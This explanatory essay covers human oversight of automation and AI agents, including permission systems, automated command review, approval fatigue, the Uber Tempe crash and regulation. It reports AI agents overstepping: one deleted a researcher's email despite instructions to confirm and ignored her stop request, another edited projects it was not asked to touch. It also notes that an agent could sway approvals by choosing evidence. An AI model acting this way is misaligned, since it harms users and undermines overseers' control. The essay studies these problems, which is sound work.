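Harel wants people to be able to cancel a machine's takeover quickly, in case the machine is wrong, but not by accident. He suggests a control that takes both hands. That might suit a control room, but a pilot who already has one hand on the stick would have to let go of it, possibly close to the ground. Some Boeing airliners, such as the 777, instead let a pilot exceed the normal limits by pulling much harder, which is also hard to do by accident and lets the pilot's hands stay where they are.

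The Ethiopian crew's experience shows that the cancellation must also last until the person reverses it, and that the person must be able to undo what the machine has already done. Autoland shows that people should also be able to take back part of the work, such as the radio, without taking back all of it.

Whether the machine should obey a cancellation depends on why it took over. An unconscious pilot can't deliberately cancel, so a deliberate cancellation is good evidence that the pilot has woken up. It is much weaker evidence that the pilot isn't disoriented. The disoriented pilots who most need the override are also the most likely to cancel it, because they may feel level while banking steeply and believe that the machine's correct recovery is a mistake.

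Most systems should probably still obey the person. LeClair and colleagues require a way for the pilot to disconnect the system and take control immediately, because the system will sometimes be wrong. The case for refusing is strongest when a cancellation would endanger someone who can't anticipate it, as at Überlingen, or when sensors can reliably detect conditions in which an action is never right, as with reverse thrust in flight.

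With Auto GCAS, the pilot may have only a second or two to notice the pull-up, judge it and override it. The override is worth having, but in practice the pilot exercises most of their control earlier, by deciding to fly with the system on.

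## How should authority be delegated to AI agents?

An *AI agent* is software that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal. Someone who gives it work knows much less about what it will do than a pilot knows about a collision avoidance system, which may perform only one manoeuvre. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks an agent to repair the program and release the new version. The agent chooses which files to read, which commands to run and in what order. It may also split the job into parts and start fixing other faults it finds.

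Function allocation usually starts with a list of tasks, but with AI agents the tasks aren't known until the work is under way, so the developer has to allocate discretion instead. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) describes *delegation* as giving instructions at the start, whereas a supervisor can adjust them as the situation changes. Work with agents usually involves both, so designers must choose which limits to set in advance and which decisions to refer back to a person.

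### Calling a play

Researchers worked on this problem well before language models. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman (2007) based their approach on a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a play without describing every player's movements because the team already knows the play, and the players still choose how to act within it. Similarly, the operator and the machine share a model that breaks large tasks into smaller ones, and the operator can delegate at any level. Miller and Parasuraman describe a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

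In a wildfire, for example, an operator could call the play "search the northern ridge" and leave the rest to the drone's software. With more time or less trust, the operator could also set a minimum height, forbid flying over the town, or draw the whole route and leave only the flying to the software. Miller and Parasuraman redefine the level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions that varies by task, so the drone has no single level. Its software might have complete control over speed and no control over where the drone goes.

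Someone has to write the plays first, which is practical for drone searches but not for everything people ask of an AI agent. Giving instructions in ordinary language avoids this limit but loses the shared model that the plays provide. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents receive vague, incomplete instructions and have to interpret them, which gives them more discretion. For example, "Clear out my inbox" could mean filing the messages or deleting them.

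Limits stated in ordinary language are weaker than limits enforced by software. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A drone's flight software can enforce a ban on flying over a town, but an agent has to interpret a ban that someone types to it. It therefore makes sense to state the goal in words and put the important limits in software that the agent doesn't control.

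Enforced limits don't capture everything the person meant. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which it had permission to do but hadn't been asked to do.

A written plan can fill part of the gap. If the agent sets out its steps before starting, the developer can correct them at whatever level of detail matters, much as an operator adjusts a play. The plan also helps determine what the agent should report later. Christopher Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that automation can't save people effort if they have to follow everything it does, so its reports should depend on what they delegated. An operator who asked only for a search of the ridge needs to know that part of it is under smoke, while one who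 drew the route also needs to know about every departure from it.

### Four kinds of authority

Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, divide an agent's authority into four kinds. (A metamodel is a template for describing how different teams work.) An agent may have authority to:

- *execute* a task somebody has given it
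- *divide* a task into smaller ones
- *initiate* new tasks without anyone asking
- *change the collaboration*, meaning who takes part, how work passes between them and which rules apply

How much authority an agent gets depends on the task, the context and the way the team coordinates. In an example from Hasan and colleagues, two agents only make suggestions while the team writes requirements for a program, but produce their own rankings when the team prioritises the requirements.

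They also combine the four kinds into five levels, which are less useful. Four permissions that an agent either has or lacks allow 16 combinations (2⁴), and the five levels cover only four of them, since the lowest two levels both grant nothing. The agents at the third level can only execute. Those at the fourth can also divide tasks and initiate new ones. An agent that may divide the repair into steps but may not start other work has no level, although that is probably what the shop wants. Keeping the four kinds separate avoids this. For the double charges, the result might look like this:

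| Authority | What the agent might do | Where a person approves | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | Edit a copy of the program and test it | Nowhere | The team can throw the copy away |
| Execute | Release the repaired program | Before the release | A bad version takes customers' money |
| Execute | Delete duplicate payment records | Before the deletion, with a backup | The loss could be permanent |
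| Divide | Find the cause, reproduce the fault in a test, correct the code | Once, on the plan | A plan is short, and an early mistake spoils the later steps |
| Initiate | Refund customers, or update an old payment library | Before each new task, though the agent may suggest any | Nobody asked for it, and it may cost money |
| Change the collaboration | Bring in a second agent, or change who approves releases | Before any change | It affects every later decision |

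The reasons in the last column are based on reversibility, stakes and ease of checking. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, apply reversibility and stakes to research, where an agent might have authority to propose an experiment but not to run it. They would delegate routine, reversible actions broadly and require stronger authorisation for costly, risky or irreversible ones.

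People can easily misjudge whether an action is reversible. The shop can restore the old program within minutes, but that doesn't return the money the new one took. Reading a file can disclose information, which nobody can undo, though it seems harmless because it changes nothing. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% of developers were more willing to allow read-only access than other kinds. But about 62% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data, which suggests that many treat reading such data differently.

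Designers can also lower the stakes, which helps when a change is hard to check. If the shop takes 10,000 orders a day, a faulty release affects about 417 of them in its first hour, but only about four if the new program handles 1% of orders at first. The agent can make checking easier by supplying a test that reproduces the double charge in the old program and passes in the new one. The developer can run the test in a minute, but still has to consider whether it covers the faults customers met.

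Without such help, an approval may mean very little. Zheng and colleagues call approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and has the power to overrule the recommendation. Otherwise the approval is ceremonial, and the person may be blamed for something they couldn't control. An agent can also influence a decision it has no authority over by choosing which evidence to show, so the release request should include the tests that failed as well as those that passed.

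The authority in the last row of the table needs the firmest limit. In Hasan's metamodel, changing the collaboration includes changing its constraints, which could include a rule that a person approves every release. An agent with this authority could remove the other approval points. The shop might let an agent add a helper that only runs tests, but only people should be able to change the approval rules.

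A refusal also needs a clear scope. When a developer refuses one step, an agent normally looks for another way to finish the task, which is welcome if the developer objected only to that step. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to let people distinguish "do not read my password file" from "do not do anything that needs my password".

### How closely do people supervise agents?

Well-placed approval points help only if people review the requests attentively. Much of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

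An experiment in the same report is more worrying. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on code with the agent, and at one point replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might do better with their own data. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

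Of the 107 developers who answered Salerno's questions about permissions, 48% said they read agents' requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (they could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. When agents explain their reasoning, 42% of respondents sometimes skip the explanation or read only part of it because of time, fatigue or the amount of text.

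People who approve an agent's actions without reading them may still be supervising it. About 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents as they work, and 52% said they check the result at the end. Anthropic's figures from February 2026, reported by The Decoder, suggest that experienced users may watch for trouble instead of approving each step. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% of the agent's turns to 9%. Watching for trouble works when the agent is editing a copy of the program, but a deletion that takes a second is finished before the user can interrupt it.

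People also seem to review agents' finished work less strictly over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that agents proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of changes written by people fell during the same months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient in general.

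Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as closely. That inference is shaky because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and the researchers did not directly measure whether the code improved.

### Could rules or software do the approving?

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they mostly offer a choice between constant permission requests and automated review that users can't easily inspect or control. A third option is for people to set rules in advance. Yan compared all three with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading private messages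 or buying a lounge pass.

| | Person approves every action | Software approves some and refers the rest | Person sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The rules did worst because most of them left the decision for later. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

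Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. The simulation also involved no real money or messages. The result still counts against the common design of giving users a page of settings and assuming that this puts them in control.

Automated review did much better in Anthropic's experiment. Its *auto mode* uses separate software to check each command and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the person. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). Also requiring human approval for every command would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%), because the testers caught just six that auto mode missed.

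Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for permission but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. That is a high rate for deletions that can't be undone. The software also checks only whether a command is dangerous, not whether the shop wants a new payment program the day before a sale.

People may be better at that second question. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Users may often reject a plan only to refine it, so the two figures don't measure how well people detect danger. They suggest that people engage more with a plan, which is about what they want, than with individual commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the shop, this favours automating checks on routine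 commands and having a person approve the plan, the release and any new task. Nobody has yet tested whether people stay attentive when they get three requests instead of 50.

### Agents in nursing

Evidence from outside software is much more limited. In *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found 28 reports of such systems and checked each for three features: the system carried out several steps towards a goal, changed what it did next based on information it obtained along the way, and used a tool, acted on its surroundings or handed over a case when the situation called for it. Thirteen reports described systems with all three features, 11 described systems that lacked at least one, and four gave too little detail to tell. Only two of the 13 evaluated nurses and AI working together with real patients.

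In an outpatient clinic, patients talked mainly to an audio chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when the software flagged an answer as uncertain. Among the 2,164 patients in the analysis, those with the chatbot were more satisfied than those who saw only nurses (an average of 3.91 against 3.39) and had to repeat themselves less. But the software failed to flag six of the 40 answers that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful, so a nurse who saw only flagged answers would miss those six.

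The other system telephoned patients before medical procedures, gave them approved instructions and collected their answers. It was not allowed to give medication advice, and a registered nurse had to review and sign off all 1,606 calls. Nurses spent an estimated 8.9 minutes preparing each patient, compared with the 20 minutes they said it usually took. The real saving is uncertain because the study had no comparison group working without the system at the same time, and the estimate was based on when nurses signed reports.

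Nurses or physicians kept authority over care in both. El Arab and colleagues avoid the word "delegation" for what the software was given, because the word has a specific professional and regulatory meaning in nursing. They found no evidence of lasting benefit to patients or of less total work for nurses over a whole episode of care. Approval also takes work, which a hospital will overlook if it counts only the minutes the agent saves.

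### Delegating without losing the skill

The developer who approves the shop's repair has to know how to find a fault in a payment program. If agents do all the repairs, that knowledge will fade, as Bainbridge warned, and new developers may never acquire it. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) reviews several relevant studies. In four experiments with 3,562 participants, people did better work with generative AI, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to what they then did alone. On average, developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library later understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

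Other studies found that it matters how AI help is designed. Pupils with unrestricted AI did better at mathematics while they had it and worse once it was taken away, but a version with limits that teachers helped set largely avoided this loss. An AI tutor for university physics produced substantial learning gains.

Trifonov and Levit propose *developmental function allocation*, which divides work between people and AI with the aim of preserving people's skills as well as producing good results. A designer first identifies the step through which people learn, then arranges for them to attempt it before the AI supplies an answer, and later tests what they can do without help. They would still let AI handle transcription or routine calculation, since people may not lose any important skills by handing these over.

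In the shop's case, diagnosis is probably the step to protect. The agent could collect the records of the double charges, then ask the developer for a likely cause before showing its own. It could still write the correction and run the tests. The later approval would also be more than a formality, because the developer could compare their own diagnosis with the agent's.

The proposal is untested and has an acknowledged drawback. People learn from struggling with a problem only if they know enough to make progress, so a beginner may need an explanation first. When a fault is losing customers money, the agent should show its diagnosis at once. The developer can work through the same fault the next day with the agent's answer hidden, provided the employer counts that time as part of the job.

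## Who is responsible when control is divided?

If an agent's repair goes wrong, the developer who approved it is the obvious person to blame, even though the agent did nearly all the work. Investigators and courts faced a similar problem after a fatal car crash in 2018.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

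| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software reclassifies her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | The software registers an imminent collision and, as designed, holds off emergency braking for one second |
| 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
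| 0.2 seconds | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez starts to steer away, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its safety drivers routinely encountered them.

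The one-second delay was meant to prevent violent braking after false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph instead of 39 if it had braked at its limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the danger, allowing a third of a second for the brakes to build up.

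Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, it had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. These decisions left Vasquez as the main safeguard. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although defence lawyers later said Vasquez was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to prevent the crash.

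The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent new ones and doesn't assign blame.

In a March letter, county attorney Sheila Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without explaining why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the car's backup driver, with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge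 that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", while the defence argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber put a single employee in the car. Uber settled with the family of Herzberg, the pedestrian killed in the crash, and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019).

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

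One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the system had too much water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also tolerated filters that kept clogging.

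Elish thinks certification can produce the same result. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then can't make sense of the situation, the autopilot still counts as working correctly, so only the pilot is left to blame.

Operators are not blamed after every accident. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault, and because the technicians could not tell that anything was wrong unless patients reported pain.

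Tempe fits the concept in some ways. Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged, although the NTSB traced much of the danger to decisions by Uber. But "limited control" poorly describes Vasquez, who could have prevented the crash by watching the road. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) reports a case that fits the phrase better. At a workshop, the engineer Missy Cummings described people who could oversee driverless cars but could not intervene to prevent a crash.

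Vasquez's control was also limited because hardly anyone can watch a nearly reliable machine attentively for hours. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber could have planned for this by checking whether its drivers were paying attention. It had cameras facing them, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's before the crash. So Vasquez may have deserved some blame and still have taken some that belonged to Uber.

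Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents and their media coverage, mostly in the United States, so it can't show how often blame goes to the wrong person. Experiments on how people assign blame have had mixed results. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed whoever violated a norm, whether human or machine, and that blaming one party more meant blaming the other less. That could explain why the operator was blamed in Tempe without any special bias against operators. Most people would recognise watching television while driving as a violation, but few would see a one-second braking delay that way.

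European aviation law offers a partial remedy called *just culture*. Johnsen and Park (2025) explain in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that, under this principle, front-line staff aren't punished for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence isn't tolerated. The principle might not have protected Vasquez, but it makes reporting problems, such as drivers losing concentration, safer for staff before somebody dies.

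### Tracking and tracing

Elish describes how people misplace responsibility. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology, asked in 2018 what a system needs so that somebody can fairly be responsible for it. They called this *meaningful human control*, a term from debates about autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain its two conditions:

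- *Tracking*: the system, including its people, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of it, and its behaviour and effects can be traced to that understanding.

A thermometer, for example, tracks temperature because its mercury rises and falls with temperature but not with humidity. A car under meaningful human control would similarly change its behaviour when somebody's safety is at stake.

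Neither condition requires anyone to be at the controls. A fighter jet's collision avoidance system can pull the jet up while the pilot is unconscious and still act on the pilot's reasons, in a way that its designers understood and tested. An approval button doesn't guarantee meaningful control, because the person who presses it may not understand what they are approving.

The Uber car failed the tracking condition. A person in the road is a reason to brake, but the software responded to that reason only if it could classify the person correctly and predict their path. It is less clear whether the car also failed the tracing condition. Uber's engineers understood the braking delay technically, but the company had no safety division and had given a safety manager's duties to its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management. Perhaps nobody had thought through what the delay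 would mean for someone crossing the road.

### Four properties for designers

The two conditions are too general to guide design, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties from them, which they illustrate with an automated car and hiring software. The table applies the properties to the Uber car.

| Property | The Uber car |
|---|---|
| People define the situations in which the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the AI stays within them. | Uber allowed tests at up to 45 mph, by day or night, where people were known to cross away from crosswalks. The car could drive there, but arguably should not have. |
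| People and the AI have suitable and compatible pictures of the situation. | The driver's tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, but no warning that the software kept reclassifying an object. The software had no information on where the driver was looking. |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system. | Vasquez had the authority to brake, but had to stay alert alone. Uber's managers had the authority to bring back the second employee. |
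| The AI's actions are explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. | Somebody at Uber chose the braking delay, but no dedicated safety manager had to judge its risks. |

The third property closely resembles the rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed authority and authority shouldn't exceed ability. For the first property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want engineers to specify where a car ought to drive, which they often leave out, and not only the roads, speeds and weather it can handle.

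Uber's changes after the crash addressed most of these failings. It limited testing to a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, put two people in each car again, and installed cameras that alert a driver who looks away for several seconds. The new software accounted for people crossing the road anywhere and braked even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

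The four properties are easy to fit to an accident once investigators have found its causes. The researchers produced them by structured brainstorming, and the two examples illustrate the properties but do not test them. Nobody has shown that a team using the properties beforehand would have noticed the braking delay.

### Is meaningful human control too vague to test?

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined and said it leaves out the circumstances in which people operate a system. A company could declare that its staff have a "proper" understanding of its software, and an inspector would have no agreed way to check the claim.

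At least one part of the idea, tracking, can be tested, though. As the thermometer example suggests, a test could change one fact at a time and check whether the system's behaviour changes when it should. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, came close to this when it sent a dummy pushing a bicycle across the path of a standard Volvo of the same model. With its factory emergency braking on, the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. A test of Uber's software could have moved the dummy from a crosswalk to the middle of a block. The car should brake in both places, because the person's life is equally valuable in either.

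Designers could test tracing by asking the responsible people to predict what the system will do in unfamiliar cases, then running those cases. For the third property, they can compare the time a person needs with the time the system allows. Drivers in Zhang's review took 2.72 seconds on average to respond, whereas the Uber car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

Johnsen and Park build such limits into their definition of meaningful human control, which is a system's ability to be controlled by people so as to avoid accidents, subject to human abilities and limitations. They observe that people can take 10 minutes to notice, understand and respond correctly to a crisis, and recommend analysing safety-critical tasks to find out what operators need. Their definition makes the concept easier to measure but narrower. Hiring software that unfairly rejects applicants causes no accident,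 so it would fall outside the definition.

The remaining vagueness is about values, so measurement can't settle it. Uber's braking delay reflected a human reason, because needless emergency braking is unpleasant and can be dangerous. But that reason carried too much weight compared with the safety of somebody in the road. People have to decide which reasons matter most before testers can say whether a system tracks the relevant ones.

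### Allocating responsibility before an accident

Courts usually consider responsibility after something has gone wrong, but safety engineers need to consider it beforehand. *What's my role?* (2024) distinguishes four senses of the word, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Role* responsibility is the duty that comes with a job. *Causal* responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, *legal* responsibility means being liable for it, and *moral* responsibility means deserving praise or blame. In the Uber crash, watching the road was Vasquez's role, while the engineers who chose the delay had some causal responsibility for the speed of the impact. Analysts can model role responsibility in advance, which lets them look for duties nobody has and risks that one organisation passes to another.

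Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025), in *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, do something similar with cognitive work analysis, a method for mapping a system's purposes and constraints before deciding who does what. They add two kinds of marker to the map. A *decision point* is where a person or machine has a choice of actions, and a *responsibility point* is where they identify the consequences of a decision.

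*Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems* (Baber, Salmon and Waterson, 2026) starts from the position that an AI system can't be responsible, so designers have to build human oversight into the organisation around it. In the paper's road maintenance example, an AI system schedules the work. Highway engineers might need a new role confirming the schedule, or traffic managers might have to take on scheduling as well. Either change would require more coordination with other staff.

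Suppose the AI postpones a bridge repair to avoid closing a busy road. The choice of date is a decision point. The engineers can judge the risk to the bridge and the traffic managers can judge the congestion, but perhaps neither group can judge both. If the organisation tells the engineers to approve the schedule, they become responsible for a trade-off they only partly understand. It is better to discover this problem before the system goes into use than during a court case.

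Baber and colleagues conclude that the AI in their case isn't simply a tool, because it operates at the level of the system's functions and so affects the system's values. However, *Constructing the Human-AI Boundary with Metaphors* (2026), which draws on 28 interviews in two Nordic transport organisations, found that practitioners sometimes framed AI as a simple tool in order to preserve accountability. This framing could keep people from disowning the AI's decisions, but it could also hide the need for a new role to check them.

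The evidence for this method is a single case study, which shows that analysts can use it to find missing roles. It doesn't show that different analysts would find the same ones, or that organisations using the method have fewer accidents or treat their staff more fairly.

### Work that people may not delegate

Another approach is to reserve certain stages of the work for people. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, call these stages *non-delegable junctures*. They object to oversight that depends on somebody watching for errors, since people watch less closely as the machine gets more reliable. They want the process to stop until a person has done their part.

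They apply the idea to qualitative content analysis, a research method in which people sort texts into categories. Suppose a team is studying interviews with nurses about alarms. Three stages would be non-delegable:

1. Researchers decide which concepts and background knowledge are relevant to the study.
2. Researchers accept, change or reject each category, although an AI agent may suggest some.
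3. Researchers discuss the finished categories with nurses or other people who know the subject.

A second agent then sorts the interviews. It can't start until the software has a record of the third stage, it can't change the categories, and it shares no working memory with the agent that suggested them. Every step leaves a record of who did it and which version of the categories they used, so someone can trace a strange result to the decision behind it. Lehle and Kaesmayr acknowledge that the record doesn't show whether an agent's stated reasons were its real ones.

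On one view, a stage is non-delegable if people define what counts as doing it well and handing it over would mean that it no longer met that definition. Discussing categories with nurses is an example, because an AI that simulated the discussion wouldn't have asked any nurses. Such stages stay with people however capable AI becomes. The weakness of this view is that almost any task can be protected this way. A hospital could define diagnosis as a doctor's judgement, which would rule out delegation even if patients did better with the software.

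The design also depends on human attention more than its inventors suggest. Although software can make the second agent wait for a signature, the person may sign without thinking about the categories. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission requests, and tired researchers might approve suggested categories just as readily. Lehle and Kaesmayr say they have no empirical validation and that the three stages apply only to this research method. A useful first test would be to have an agent suggest some plainly bad categories and count how many the researchers reject.

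### What do the rules require?

Regulators have chosen different ways to keep people responsible. The table compares European AI law, the work of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and the code for autonomous ships from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency.

| Rule | Main requirement or classification | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI must design it so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. | Law since 2024, with application postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
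| EASA's classes of AI | Applicants classify a system by how it divides decisions and authority between the AI and its user. | Guidance since 2024, with detailed specifications put out to consultation in November 2025 |
| IMO's code for autonomous ships | Every ship has a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. | Voluntary code scheduled for adoption in May 2026, with a mandatory version planned for 2032 |

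Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026 but have been delayed. AIhub describes the delay as part of a wider retreat, because the EU has also withdrawn its planned AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

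EASA is more specific about the division of work and defines three levels of AI. The first covers AI that supplies information or advice. The second, human-AI teaming, has two classes. In *cooperation*, the AI carries out tasks under the user's direction, and the user keeps full authority. In *collaboration*, the user and the AI work towards a shared goal and adjust their plans together, and the user has only partial authority. At the third level, the AI acts largely or entirely without supervision. A cockpit assistant that enters a new route on the pilot's instructions is cooperating, while one that works out with the pilot where to divert after an engine failure is collaborating. Under these classes, designers must state how much authority the pilot has, which Article 14 leaves open.

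The IMO's rule is the simplest and ensures that a particular person is always answerable for the ship. It could also turn that person into a moral crumple zone. A master ashore who loses the data link to a ship can do very little, but is still responsible for it. The requirement that the master have the means to intervene is therefore essential, but a working link isn't enough if the master doesn't have time to understand the situation.

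### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people doing things that research suggests people can't do reliably, such as spotting a wrong prediction. The rules legitimise software that governments might otherwise have rejected, because officials can reassure the public that a human makes the final decision. They also move the blame from the agencies and companies that chose the software to the employee who used it.

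Much of the evidence supports Green's first claim. Misleading predictions badly impaired nurses' judgement, and few testers refused a coding agent's dangerous command. But oversight sometimes works: people and an AI classified birds better together than either did alone, because the people could often tell when the AI was wrong. Removing the human from every decision would also leave some people with nobody to appeal to. Green's objection is therefore much stronger against rules that assume oversight works than against oversight that somebody has tested.

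Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight will work, then submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use it. The process would be slow, and an agency could still choose favourable evidence, but the proposal addresses a gap in Article 14, which requires designers to make effective oversight possible but does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

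Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, raises the same problem for nuclear plants, asking when human oversight is fulfilled and whether it can exist "without human insight". Bye also suggests what he calls a wild idea, mixing bad advice with good so that operators have to stay active. This could cause an accident in a working control room, but in a simulator it would show how often operators catch bad advice. If they caught 19 of 20 planted errors, a regulator would have some reason to count them as a safeguard. If they caught three, the designers would need another safeguard, and it would be unfair to blame the operators for the errors they missed.
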